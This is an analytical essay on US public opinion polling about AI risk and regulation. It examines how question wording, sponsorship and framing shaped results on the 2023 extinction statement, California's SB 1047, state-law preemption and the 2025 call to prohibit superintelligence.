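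People who sign up for paid surveys are not a random sample of the country, so Elsey and Moss adjusted the results. They first estimated how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. They then used census figures to work out how many Americans have each combination of those traits, and predicted what the whole population would have said. Researchers often use this method to forecast elections, but it fails if Prolific members differ from other people with the same traits, for instance if retired Republicans who take online surveys are more at ease with technology than those who don't. Elsey and Moss checked whether people who rarely go online gave different answers. Those people tended to be more worried about AI, so the online sample probably did not exaggerate concern. This was careful work by the standards of the field. *What Does the Public Think About AI?*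 (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) examined the sampling methods of 112 studies and found that 43% used online samples without any quotas or adjustments. Only 18% used probability samples, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection.

Both activists and skeptics could cite the results. Of the respondents, 51% favored a pause and 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. But 72% said that in their daily lives they worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects, and 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, while 31% expected the reverse. Only 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, though 22% thought so for the next fifty years. Asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and about 4% chose AI, which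 also ranked behind climate change, asteroids and pandemics.

That 4% is a harsh measure, because somebody who ranked AI a close second counts the same as somebody who had never thought about it. When YouGov let people rate nine possible causes separately in the same month, 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, which put AI fifth. Campaigners can therefore truthfully say that nearly half the country fears extinction from AI, and opponents can reply, just as truthfully, that one person in 25 considers it the main danger. This was a long way from a mandate to halt AI. Elsey and Moss concluded that the public would probably welcome well-designed regulation, but that more extreme positions might have "little mass appeal".

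### A poll with a purpose

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) launched that summer with a poll of 1,001 voters, which YouGov conducted between July 18 and 21. Of those voters, 70% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, and 72% preferred slowing AI development, compared with 8% who preferred speeding it up. AIPI's announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, identifies the founder as Daniel Colson, who had earlier co-founded a financial services company and a personal assistant company, but it does not name any funders.

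The institute openly wanted to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and to "pressure lawmakers to take action". It described its core mission as showing that the public had valid concerns and wanted regulation. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* described the institute more neutrally, as a think tank that aimed to measure public opinion and offer policy expertise.

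YouGov did the interviewing, and the institute published the full results, so critics could check them. But other polls on the same sentence suggest that 70% was high. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 American adults and found that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. In Britain, Public First found that 48% agreed and 12% disagreed. A UK government survey of several countries found agreement ranging from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea. Differences in the populations and answer options may explain these gaps as much as differences in the sponsors do, since fewer people usually agree when a poll offers a neutral answer.

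Others have nonetheless used the poll with the highest number. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard and used the institute's 70% as their national benchmark. Soares gave the talk and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. The paper also reports a 2024 survey in which only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the sentence. PauseAI's web page *Polls and surveys* includes the poll that produced the 70%, but names YouGov rather than the advocacy group that commissioned it, so a reader would reasonably take it for YouGov's own research.

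A more serious problem is how the institute connected its findings to its demands. It acknowledged that much public discussion of AI was about jobs and that AI was less salient than other political issues, but said it would concentrate on catastrophe and extinction. It then told politicians that they "must act aggressively" if they wanted to represent the American people. Voters had said they preferred slower development to faster. The institute itself added the call for aggressive action and chose to put extinction ahead of jobs. This is substitution, though a mild case, because the institute published its reasons in the same document as its numbers. It could have said that most voters favored caution and that the institute itself wanted aggressive action, and lost very little by doing so.

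### How a question can produce agreement

Elsey and Moss worried that some of their respondents had given "pseudo-opinions", because in April 2023 GPT-4 was a month old and hardly anyone had an opinion about a six-month pause. Political scientists have had the same worry since Philip Converse's essay *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Converse used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. When asked whether the government should leave matters such as electric power and housing to private business, many people reversed their answer from one interview to the next, with no sign that anything had persuaded them. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views and that the rest gave almost random answers, which he called nonattitudes.

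Zaller offered a gentler explanation in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his view, people do have thoughts about an issue, but these are half-formed and conflicting, and people answer from whichever ones are on their minds. Somebody who has just watched a film about killer robots may answer differently from somebody who has just used a chatbot to plan a holiday, and either might have given the other's answer a day later. The pollster's words can also bring a thought to mind.

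In its second poll, YouGov first asked about the end of the human race without mentioning any causes, and 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that it would happen. When YouGov later asked about particular causes, 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would end the human race. These results can't both reflect fixed beliefs, because anyone who fears that nuclear war will end humanity must also fear that humanity will end. YouGov's explanation was that naming a cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned. A poll that names AI as a possible cause of extinction will therefore find more worry about it than people had before they were asked.

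How a poll describes AI may also affect the answers. In January 2023 Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, whereas Elsey and Moss found 48% three months later. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile machines. Monmouth also offered fewer answer options, so the description may not explain the whole gap.

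Survey researchers have another reason to distrust the extinction polls because some people agree with almost any statement an interviewer reads to them. In the 1970s Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser told one group of Americans that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and told another group the reverse. Majorities of both groups agreed. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* records that 84% of Americans in a survey published in 2019 agreed that AI "requires careful management". This is weak evidence that the public was alarmed years before ChatGPT, because few people would argue for careless management of anything, and 82% agreed with the same statement about robots. In the same survey, 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it.

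The extinction sentence is also awkward to reject, since disagreeing can sound like indifference to everyone's death. Rethink Priorities tried to test for this by asking people both whether they agreed with the sentence and whether they supported it; 59% agreed and 58% supported it. The similar results are only weak evidence that this awkwardness didn't affect the answers, because every respondent answered both questions about the same sentence, and anyone who wanted to seem consistent would have repeated their first answer.

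There is only weak evidence so far that famous signatories also push the numbers up, though they might be expected to, because people who haven't thought about an issue often borrow an opinion from someone who has. Support for a pause was 61% when YouGov's question mentioned the 1,000 technology leaders and their fears, and 57% when it didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Activists can fairly say that most of the support was there without any mention of the experts. But many respondents had probably seen the letter in the news by then, so the signatories may have influenced even people whose question didn't mention them.

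### Why some people said no

Rethink Priorities also asked a new sample of 1,101 people to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* groups the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes. The most common objection, which 36% raised, was that other problems mattered more. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. Another 23% said that AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said that it was not a threat yet. One respondent said that Siri still couldn't take down a text message. Fewer than one in ten said that people would always keep AI under control. Some people gave more than one reason.

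Several people who rejected the sentence wanted careful monitoring of AI or feared that governments would use it against their own citizens. They objected to the comparison with nuclear war, or to the word "extinction", and might well have supported a law on AI safety. So it would be wrong to count the 26% who disagreed in the national poll as opponents of regulation. The comments came from a small, unweighted sample, and people often explain their opinions badly, but they do show that people can answer "disagree" for many different reasons.

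People who agreed probably meant equally varied things. Rethink Priorities noted that some might read the statement as ranking AI equal to nuclear war, and others as saying only that AI belongs somewhere on a list of risks. It did not analyze the comments of those who agreed, because many simply repeated that AI was risky. This is awkward for activists, who want to speak for the majority but have much less evidence of its reasons than of the minority's.

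Rethink Priorities also misreported a result from the study in its press release, *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*. The release gave 7.9% as the share of respondents who thought AI was not yet a threat. The study's figure was 21.6%, and 7.9% was the share who said this and also said that other priorities mattered more. The mistake was presumably honest, but it made one of the most common objections look rare.

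### Worry that keeps turning up

Activists can reasonably reply that if people were inventing their answers, a majority should favor caution in one poll and oppose it in the next. That hasn't happened. AI Impacts, a research group, listed 45 high-quality surveys in *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), which it updated until January 2024. In a September 2023 summary of the polls, it found that concern was high, that most people preferred slowing AI down to speeding it up, and that most supported a pause on some development but not a ban on AI.

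This reply rules out the idea that everyone answered at random with equal odds, which would never produce 72% against 8%. It is weaker against the idea that people answered at random but were more likely to agree. Suppose that nobody has a settled view, but each person has a 70% chance of agreeing with any solemn warning about AI. A poll of 1,000 people will find about 700 in agreement, and a poll of the same people a year later will find about 700 again, even though some 420 of them will have changed their answer. Converse found something similar in the 1950s, when the overall percentages were far steadier than individual people's answers. To find out how firmly Americans hold their views on AI, pollsters would have to question the same people more than once.

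Even so, a habit of agreeing can't explain everything. Elsey and Moss (2025), in *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, showed people several statements about AI. Respondents tended to agree both that AI posed severe dangers and that ethical problems such as bias deserved attention ahead of more speculative harms, though activists often treat these positions as rivals. If respondents had simply agreed with whatever they read, they would also have agreed that developers should speed AI up. On average they slightly disagreed, and those who agreed with the warnings were less likely to want acceleration. The public's preference for caution therefore seems real, though it is general rather than specific to extinction.

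The best independent evidence on how this has changed comes from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The question doesn't mention experts or catastrophe, or ask people to agree with a statement. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It had reached 52% by the summer of 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026, after three more years in which campaigning continued and AI became much more capable. Pew used slightly different wording in 2021, but this can't explain a jump that came after 2022. ChatGPT, the letter and the statement on extinction all came out within six months of one another, so nobody can tell from these figures how much the campaigners contributed to the rise.

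Overall concern has stayed flat, but the gap between younger and older adults has narrowed. In 2023, 42% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, compared with 61% of those over 65. By 2026, the figures were 55% and 59%. Jobs are a growing part of the worry. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years has risen from 64% in 2024 to 71% now.

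People may also worry more deeply than they did, which Pew's question doesn't measure. In Rethink Priorities' surveys, the share who worried little or not at all in their daily lives fell from 72% in April 2023 to 56% in early 2025. That is still a majority, and the figure doesn't show whether the others would vote on the issue. But the 72% a skeptic might quote and the 70% an activist might quote are equally out of date, since both come from surveys taken less than eight months after ChatGPT's release.

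## Rival polls on AI legislation

Most of the 2023 polls tested general statements about AI. In 2024 pollsters could ask about a specific bill, California's SB 1047. The California Legislature's final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, test whether it could cause disasters such as mass-casualty attacks, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules.

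Both houses passed the bill in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. By then both sides had polls to cite. The first was David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). According to The American Prospect, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, commissioned it. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) ran several more, beginning with its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce then released a poll unfavorable to the bill, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), which Rosenblatt carried out for the polling firm Bold Decision.

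Two more polls followed in September. One was *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) by Economic Security Project Action, whose California arm also co-sponsored the bill. For the other, AIPI agreed on the questions with Dean Ball of George Mason University's Mercatus Center, who opposed the bill. AIPI published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

| Dates in 2024 | Who commissioned or released it | Sample | Arguments respondents read | Support | Oppose |
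|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 18–22 | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 800 likely California voters | None against | 77% | Not given |
| July 9 | AI Policy Institute | 1,000 Californians | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
| August 9–12 | California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters | Only against | 28% | 46% |
| September 11–13 | Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | None against | 78% | 12% |
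| September 13–14 | AI Policy Institute and Dean Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | Both sides | 62% | 25% |

### How the wording moved the answer

The two polls with the highest support used almost the same text. Companies building "the next generation of most powerful AI systems" would have to test them before release. If a test showed that a system could disrupt the financial system, shut down the power grid or create biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the attorney general. Neither text mentioned costs or critics. Respondents who said no were therefore rejecting safeguards even for a system that testing had shown could create biological weapons.

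AIPI's July question also began with safety tests and liability for catastrophes, but it included arguments from both sides. Respondents read that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons, while opponents thought the supporters were "fear mongering" and that the bill would create red tape, drive companies out of California and hit small and open-source developers hardest. Support was 18 points lower than in May and 22% were not sure, but most respondents still favored the bill after reading this fairly blunt case against it.

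The Chamber's poll was worded very differently. Before the question about the bill, respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. The state has about 18 million jobs in all. The question itself had three parts that respondents read before giving an opinion, and each can be checked against the law.

According to the first part, SB 1047 would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed." The bill did at that point include a new Frontier Model Division, but its job was to oversee compliance with safety rules. According to the second part, "small startup companies" could face fines in the tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats." The size of the fines is about right, since the final text allowed up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first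 violation and up to 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that cost $100 million. But few small startups spend $100 million training a model, or the $10 million on adapting someone else's that would bring them under the law. Those fines also applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

The third part said that "burdensome regulations" might drive companies and jobs away. The question did not mention safety tests, catastrophes or any reason to support the bill. Denise Davis, a Chamber spokeswoman, told The American Prospect that the question came directly from language in the bill, and she pointed to the penalties. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that the question "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring." Judging by the text, Wiener is mostly right.

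No pollster randomly varied one line at a time, so nobody can say how many points each phrase added or removed. But the argument that companies might leave California can't alone explain the 46% opposition in the Chamber's poll, because AIPI's respondents read it too and only 20% of them opposed the bill. The Chamber's false description of who would pay and its omission of any case for the bill probably explain most of the difference.

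The poll that AIPI designed with Ball is the best of the set, because each side had a chance to object to the other's wording. After the opening question, respondents read a fuller case from each side, including the argument that the federal government should handle long-term risks, and 54% agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents. They then read who was on each side. Supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and a large union, while opponents included Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and the mayor of San Francisco. After reading this, 48% sided with supporters and 33% with opponents, which cut the supporters' lead to 15 points from 37 on the opening question.

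Democrats account for much of the change. Their support fell from 68% on the first question to 50% on the last, while Republicans' fell from 53% to 47%. Siding with one camp is not quite the same as supporting a bill, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, many Democrats seem to have held their first opinion weakly enough to reconsider when they learned that Pelosi disagreed. A legislator who expected a well-funded campaign against the bill would have had reason to consider the 48% as well as the 62%.

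Even so, the rival polls contradict each other less than their sponsors suggested. Bold Decision never asked whether AI companies should have to test their products. In its last question, it asked which level of government should make "policies for the safe and responsible development of AI", without asking whether there should be any. No poll in the set found that most Californians opposed safety rules, and even the Chamber's question did not produce a majority against the bill.

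### Opinions on an unfamiliar bill

Nobody knows how many respondents had heard of SB 1047 before a pollster described it to them. AIPI did not ask about this in its July survey. Bold Decision asked how much people had heard about artificial intelligence, and 87% said "a lot" or "some," but that does not measure awareness of the bill.

These answers still have some value. Jurors usually know nothing about a case until they hear it, yet they can reach a sensible verdict. A respondent can likewise apply a settled belief, such as that companies should test dangerous products, to a bill she has just read about. Her support then depends on the bill being as the pollster described it. She could oppose the Chamber's version without contradicting herself, since she would be judging a different bill. Her answers are more likely to be nonattitudes when pollsters ask about details she has never considered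 than when they ask about that general belief.

AIPI's July survey shows this happening, because the same 1,000 people answered a series of increasingly specific questions.

| What respondents considered | In favor | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requiring safety measures for advanced AI | 74% | 5% | 20% |
| SB 1047, after arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| Newsom signing the bill if it passed | 52% | 14% | 34% |
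| Their own legislators voting for it | 47% | 15% | 38% |

Those in favor outnumbered those against on every line, so supporters could fairly say that voters leaned their way. But support was 27 points lower on the last line than on the first, mostly because more people answered "not sure." These people wanted safeguards but did not know whether they wanted this bill. The survey also asked whether SB 1047 was too aggressive, not aggressive enough or just right, with no "not sure" option, and 60% chose "just right." Some of them must have been among the 38% who couldn't say whether their legislators should vote for it.

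The Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) described the July result, 59% in favor, as "broad and overwhelming support." The support was broad, but "overwhelming" overstates it. The AI Policy Institute went further in August, when the AI company Anthropic was asking for amendments. Its new poll found 65% in favor of the bill as it stood and 25% against, and its director, Daniel Colson, announced an "undeniable public mandate" for the version without technology companies' changes.

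On August 15 Wiener amended the bill in response to industry advice. His changes included removing the Frontier Model Division, which 56% of AIPI's respondents had wanted to keep. The poll with Ball, a month later, described the amended bill and found 62% in favor and 25% against, practically the same result. If the public had given a mandate for the stronger version, support should have dropped after the amendments. The majority seems to have favored having an AI safety bill, but Colson presented it as a majority for the draft he preferred.

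Newsom's veto raised the same problem. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted." He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, when smaller ones might be as dangerous, and ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. This may not have been his whole reason, given how hard the industry had lobbied, but the position is coherent, and a voter who told a pollster that she wanted safeguards could hold it too. None of the poll questions above covered whether the law should single out models by size or by use.

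The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* quotes Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, which co-sponsored the bill. She said that most Californians wanted leaders "to prioritize AI safety" and that the veto exposed a "dangerous disconnect between public interest and policy action." The polls support her first point, but Newsom had not denied it. She had better evidence for the narrower complaint that far more voters had wanted him to sign the bill than to veto it. Supporters of the bill could cite the 74% figure, but so could supporters of SB 53, a lighter law that Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

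### The fight over state laws

In 2025 the argument moved to Congress, where the industry's allies wanted a federal law to override state AI laws (known as preemption). House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into that year's budget bill, but the Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1. Supporters tried again in November through a military spending bill. In 2026 the dispute turned to a federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

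Supporters of preemption could already cite the Chamber's poll, in which 51% of Californians thought that AI policy was best made at the federal level and 25% preferred the states. But preferring federal rules is different from wanting to block state rules while Congress does nothing. When AIPI and Ball asked voters about that choice, 47% said that California should take the lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34% said that only the federal government should regulate. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, a survey of 1,022 voters for a group that campaigns on children and technology, found that 73% wanted both levels to regulate. Together, these results suggest that people like the idea of national rules but don't want to give up state rules to get them.

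Opponents of preemption have also polled individual districts. Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) announced that Obernolte's constituents opposed his "efforts to weaken AI laws." Tech Oversight Project (2026) reported surveys of 866 likely voters in his district and 637 in Trahan's. An advantage of district polls over national ones is that they cover the people who can vote the representative out. But "weaken" is the group's word. Obernolte would presumably say he wants one national standard instead of many, and a pollster who used his words would expect a different answer.

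The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen makes the broadest claim in this dispute. In an April memo, *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), it tells lawmakers that anyone aligned with AI and Big Tech is "on the wrong side of public opinion." The memo lists two dozen poll results with their sponsors and dates, so readers can check them.

The memo's figures mostly match the published results. According to the memo, nearly three in five voters opposed the ten-year ban on state laws, including half of Republicans. Common Sense Media, which published the poll, gives 59% and 50%. The memo also reports that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development in August 2023, which matches AIPI's announcement. However, it reports that 81% agreed Congress should not stop states from protecting children online, while Common Sense Media reports 70% on a similar question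 about AI and technology rules. These may be two questions from the same survey.

More importantly, the memo emphasizes that voters trust the states over the federal government by more than three to one, but omits that 73% wanted both to regulate. It cites a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favored a careful approach to AI, though Fox also reported in its headline that voters didn't know who should steer. Five of the entries come from AIPI, so the two dozen results are less independent than they look. The memo refers to polls from "the past decade," but the oldest one it lists is from December 2021.

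In its summary, Public Citizen also writes that voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment," but none of the polls it lists found that. They found majorities for slower development, safety testing, labels on deepfakes and parental controls, all of which people can support without opposing AI. The closest result came from a poll in which 17% said that nobody should ever develop "expert-level" AI.

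Opposition to preemption has firmer support, though less than "overwhelming" implies. In a November 2025 poll that the memo cites, 57% opposed using the military bill to block state laws and 19% favored it. Among Trump voters the split was 43% to 25%, which leaves about a third with no opinion. These polls were about bans on state regulation, so they don't show what people would think of a federal law that overrode the states but set strict rules of its own. Both sides in Congress now claim to offer such rules or to defend the states until someone does, and a voter who wants AI regulated could support either side.

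The memo's warning is partly an electoral threat, and here the older California data suggest caution. When AIPI asked in July 2024 how a state legislator's support for SB 1047 would affect their vote, 38% said it would make them more likely to vote for that legislator, 16% said less likely, and 47% said it would make no difference. People also tend to overstate how much any single issue will sway them. (The 2026 midterms offered a better test.)

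State campaigners have kept polling on individual measures. GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reports general support in Massachusetts for nine measures, including 24-hour reporting of urgent safety problems, protection for whistleblowers and penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, which works on AI safety policy, told GBH his impression was that people felt "a little powerless" and wanted to act through their elected representatives. Lawmakers learn more from questions about individual measures than from questions about "regulation," but such questions also tend to make a bill look more popular than it is. In California, the safety requirements polled better than the package that contained them.

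### Do people care how governments regulate AI?

A group can claim voters' support for a particular kind of AI law only if voters have views beyond a general wish for safety. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether people have such views with 14,239 participants in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They ran a conjoint experiment rather than asking for opinions one at a time. Participants chose between pairs of proposals whose features varied at random, which lets researchers work out how much each feature affects the choice.

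Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, put either governments or technology firms in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. After reading a short account of the benefits and risks, every participant judged nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

Aiming at safety helped a proposal most, making it 12.5 percentage points more likely to win than one that aimed at innovation. That average includes pairs in which both proposals had the same aim. Where the aims differed, a rough calculation suggests that people chose safety about 61% of the time. The safety effect was 22 points in Britain and 17 in the United States, but in China and India it was too small to distinguish from chance. The other two features, putting governments in charge and making the rules international, each added about three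 points.

People have views about the form of regulation, but mostly about its purpose. Their other preferences look fragile. Whichever proposal appeared first won 56% of the time, so its place on the screen influenced people more than whether governments or companies would write the rules. The random design keeps this from distorting the averages. The preference for government also grew stronger from the first topic to the later ones, so some participants may have been forming it as they went along. About four in ten failed a test of whether they were reading carefully, although those who passed had slightly stronger preferences.

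Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach, which favors innovation and leaves much to companies, does not match what Americans want. Their data support this on safety, and activists can rely on this finding more than on most single-question polls, because participants who chose safety had to give up something else of value. The study gives less support to the claim that the public wants a treaty, because Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, though on average people in the study rated both kinds favorably. The experiment did not compare state with federal rules, or a law like SB 1047 with the approach Newsom preferred.

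The paper did find that people with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs differed from people with none of these advantages. They cared less about putting safety over innovation, by 8.5 points, and more about having governments in charge, by a similar margin. This comparison was exploratory. Most people who draft AI bills, lobby on them or commission polls about them belong to the more advantaged group, so they may well care more than the public does about which institution makes the rules.

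## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

SB 1047 would have let companies keep building more capable models as long as they took precautions. The one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released on October 22, 2025, went much further. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in." A short accompanying note lists dangers ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction.

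FLI's 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months. The new statement sets no end date for the prohibition and does not specify who would impose it or how they would enforce it.

More than 15,000 people had signed by the evening of the launch, according to the Future of Life Institute newsletter, and Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* soon put the total above 50,000. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* names some of the more surprising signatories, who also included five Nobel laureates and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. (FLI gives money to Transformer's publisher, as the article discloses.)

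### Public consent as a condition

Unlike the 2023 letters, the statement makes public consent part of its demand, which strengthens its claim to legitimacy. Someone who doesn't share FLI's fears, and thinks talk of extinction is science fiction, can still believe that companies shouldn't build a machine cleverer than everyone without first asking the public. The demand also doesn't depend on the public already having an opinion.

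The statement gives the public limited power, though. Both conditions have to hold, so people could block superintelligence but could not approve it while scientists still disagreed about its safety. FLI also wants public consent only for lifting the prohibition, not for imposing it.

This asymmetry has a good defense. A surgeon needs a patient's consent to operate but not to leave her alone, and companies building superintelligence are exposing people to a risk they never agreed to. But refusing to operate can also kill a patient. In FLI's own poll, 58% of Americans thought ending disease, aging and death was a good reason to develop AI of this kind. Anyone who expects such benefits will want a say in whether to give them up.

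"Strong public buy-in" is also vague, because the statement does not specify which public, how large a majority, or who would measure it. FLI's poll found that 30% of American adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. If buy-in required two thirds of them to agree and that 30% did not change their minds, opposition from another 4% could keep the prohibition in place indefinitely. If it required two thirds of humanity, nobody would have a way to measure it.

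FLI has already begun to measure public buy-in. In the launch announcement, Hardin cites the institute's poll and writes that superintelligence "sorely lacks" such support. That may well be true, but FLI wants the prohibition, so it is a poor judge of whether the public has agreed to end it. The demand would be more legitimate if its signatories named an independent body to judge public buy-in and promised to accept its decision.

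### What a signature authorizes

People who sign a statement accept it more clearly than people who answer a poll, because they have seen the text, know who is circulating it, and choose to add their names. Read literally, the statement's "we" refers to its signatories, so it makes a modest representative claim that passes Saward's test of acceptance. FLI can tell a senator that tens of thousands of people have asked for this prohibition.

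It can't use their signatures to speak for anyone else. Even if all 50,000 early signatories had been American adults, they would have made up about one American adult in 5,000, and many live elsewhere. Olson's argument applies here too, so not signing is not evidence of opposition. The total is also approximate. plex (2025), in a forum post also titled *Statement on Superintelligence*, noted that people could sign through the campaigning site Eko, which seemed to check signatures less strictly, and that those signatures counted towards the total.

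Supporters put more weight on who signed than on how many. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Meghan Markle, the Duchess of Sussex, who rarely agree on politics. Legislators can see from this that the demand doesn't belong to one party. But a varied group can still be unrepresentative, because its members chose themselves, and neither Bannon's listeners nor Markle's admirers authorized them to sign on their behalf.

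The signatories' reasons presumably vary as much as their politics. A bishop might fear for human dignity, and a general might fear a rival power. The statement suits this variety well because it lists many dangers without requiring anyone to accept all of them. If FLI later cited all the signatories as people alarmed about extinction, it would be substituting its own reasons for theirs.

According to the accompanying note, the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures "oppose a rush to superintelligence." Common knowledge means that people know something and also know that others know it. This is a sensible aim if a majority is silent because each person thinks she is alone. But a person who opposes a rush may only want companies to slow down, not a prohibition. The signatories also endorsed only the statement's one sentence, not everything FLI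 said at the launch, such as Aguirre's remark that humanity finds the companies' conduct unacceptable.

### Where the 64% comes from

FLI used a poll as evidence about people who hadn't signed. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the results from 2,000 American adults, whom the firm reached by text message and through an online panel between September 29 and October 5, 2025. It gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, but the real uncertainty is probably larger because people on online panels have usually volunteered for them.

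Hardly anyone could have answered without an explanation, so respondents read descriptions of two kinds of AI. "Expert-level AI" could pursue complex goals on its own and match skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks. "Superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, such as inventing new technologies, outmaneuvering human organizations and designing even better AI systems. Respondents also read that many researchers thought AI could go from expert-level to superhuman in only months or weeks, that proponents expected "enormous benefits", and that critics warned of "extreme risks".

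This is a fairly balanced description, and the answers about benefits and risks were also balanced. Of the respondents, 67% thought that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% thought that potential human extinction was a good reason not to. Many respondents held both views, so a campaigner could cite the second figure and an AI company the first.

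The poll also covered how companies should proceed with each kind of AI. The table combines Bryson Gillette's figures with the more detailed shares that FLI and Transformer published. The figures for normal business processes come from subtraction.

| How development should proceed | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only after confirmation that it is controllable and safe | 40% | 34% |
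| Answers the pollster classed as "ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | About 12% | About 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |

The often-quoted 64% is the sum of the top two answers for superhuman AI. Of all respondents, 30% rejected the technology forever, and 34% would accept it once someone had shown that it was safe.

FLI can fairly add the two groups together to say that nearly two thirds of Americans think nobody should build superhuman AI yet, since both groups held that view. But they disagree about what should happen later. The 34% are closer to the statement, which allows the prohibition to end, whereas the 30% would presumably keep it even if scientists and most of the public came to support ending it. Neither answer mentions public buy-in, so the poll can't show that people want that condition.

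The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) also reports that 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. This is a different result from the other 64% figure, though the two are easy to confuse. The pause figure comes from a list of approaches that people rated separately, and they could support as many as they liked.

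Many respondents did support several approaches. "Slow, heavily regulated" development had 73% support, so at least 37% of respondents supported both that and an immediate pause. That means well over half of those who wanted a pause also supported letting development continue slowly. Some perhaps saw heavy regulation as what should follow the pause, or as the next best option. Others may have approved of anything that sounded careful. Among people who worked in AI or machine learning, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, but 52% supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have supported both.

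FLI's other main figure is less fair. FLI reports that only 5% support the "status quo of fast, unregulated development", but that is the share who chose the extreme answer, "as quickly as possible". People who are content with the way things are going would more naturally choose "normal business processes". In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 19% thought AI was advancing at about the right pace, and Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports a share of 27% in an AP-NORC poll that October. Those polls were about AI in general, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the status quo has several times as many supporters as FLI implied. Tegmark's figure of 95% against a race to superintelligence has the same flaw, since it includes the roughly 11% who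 would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes.

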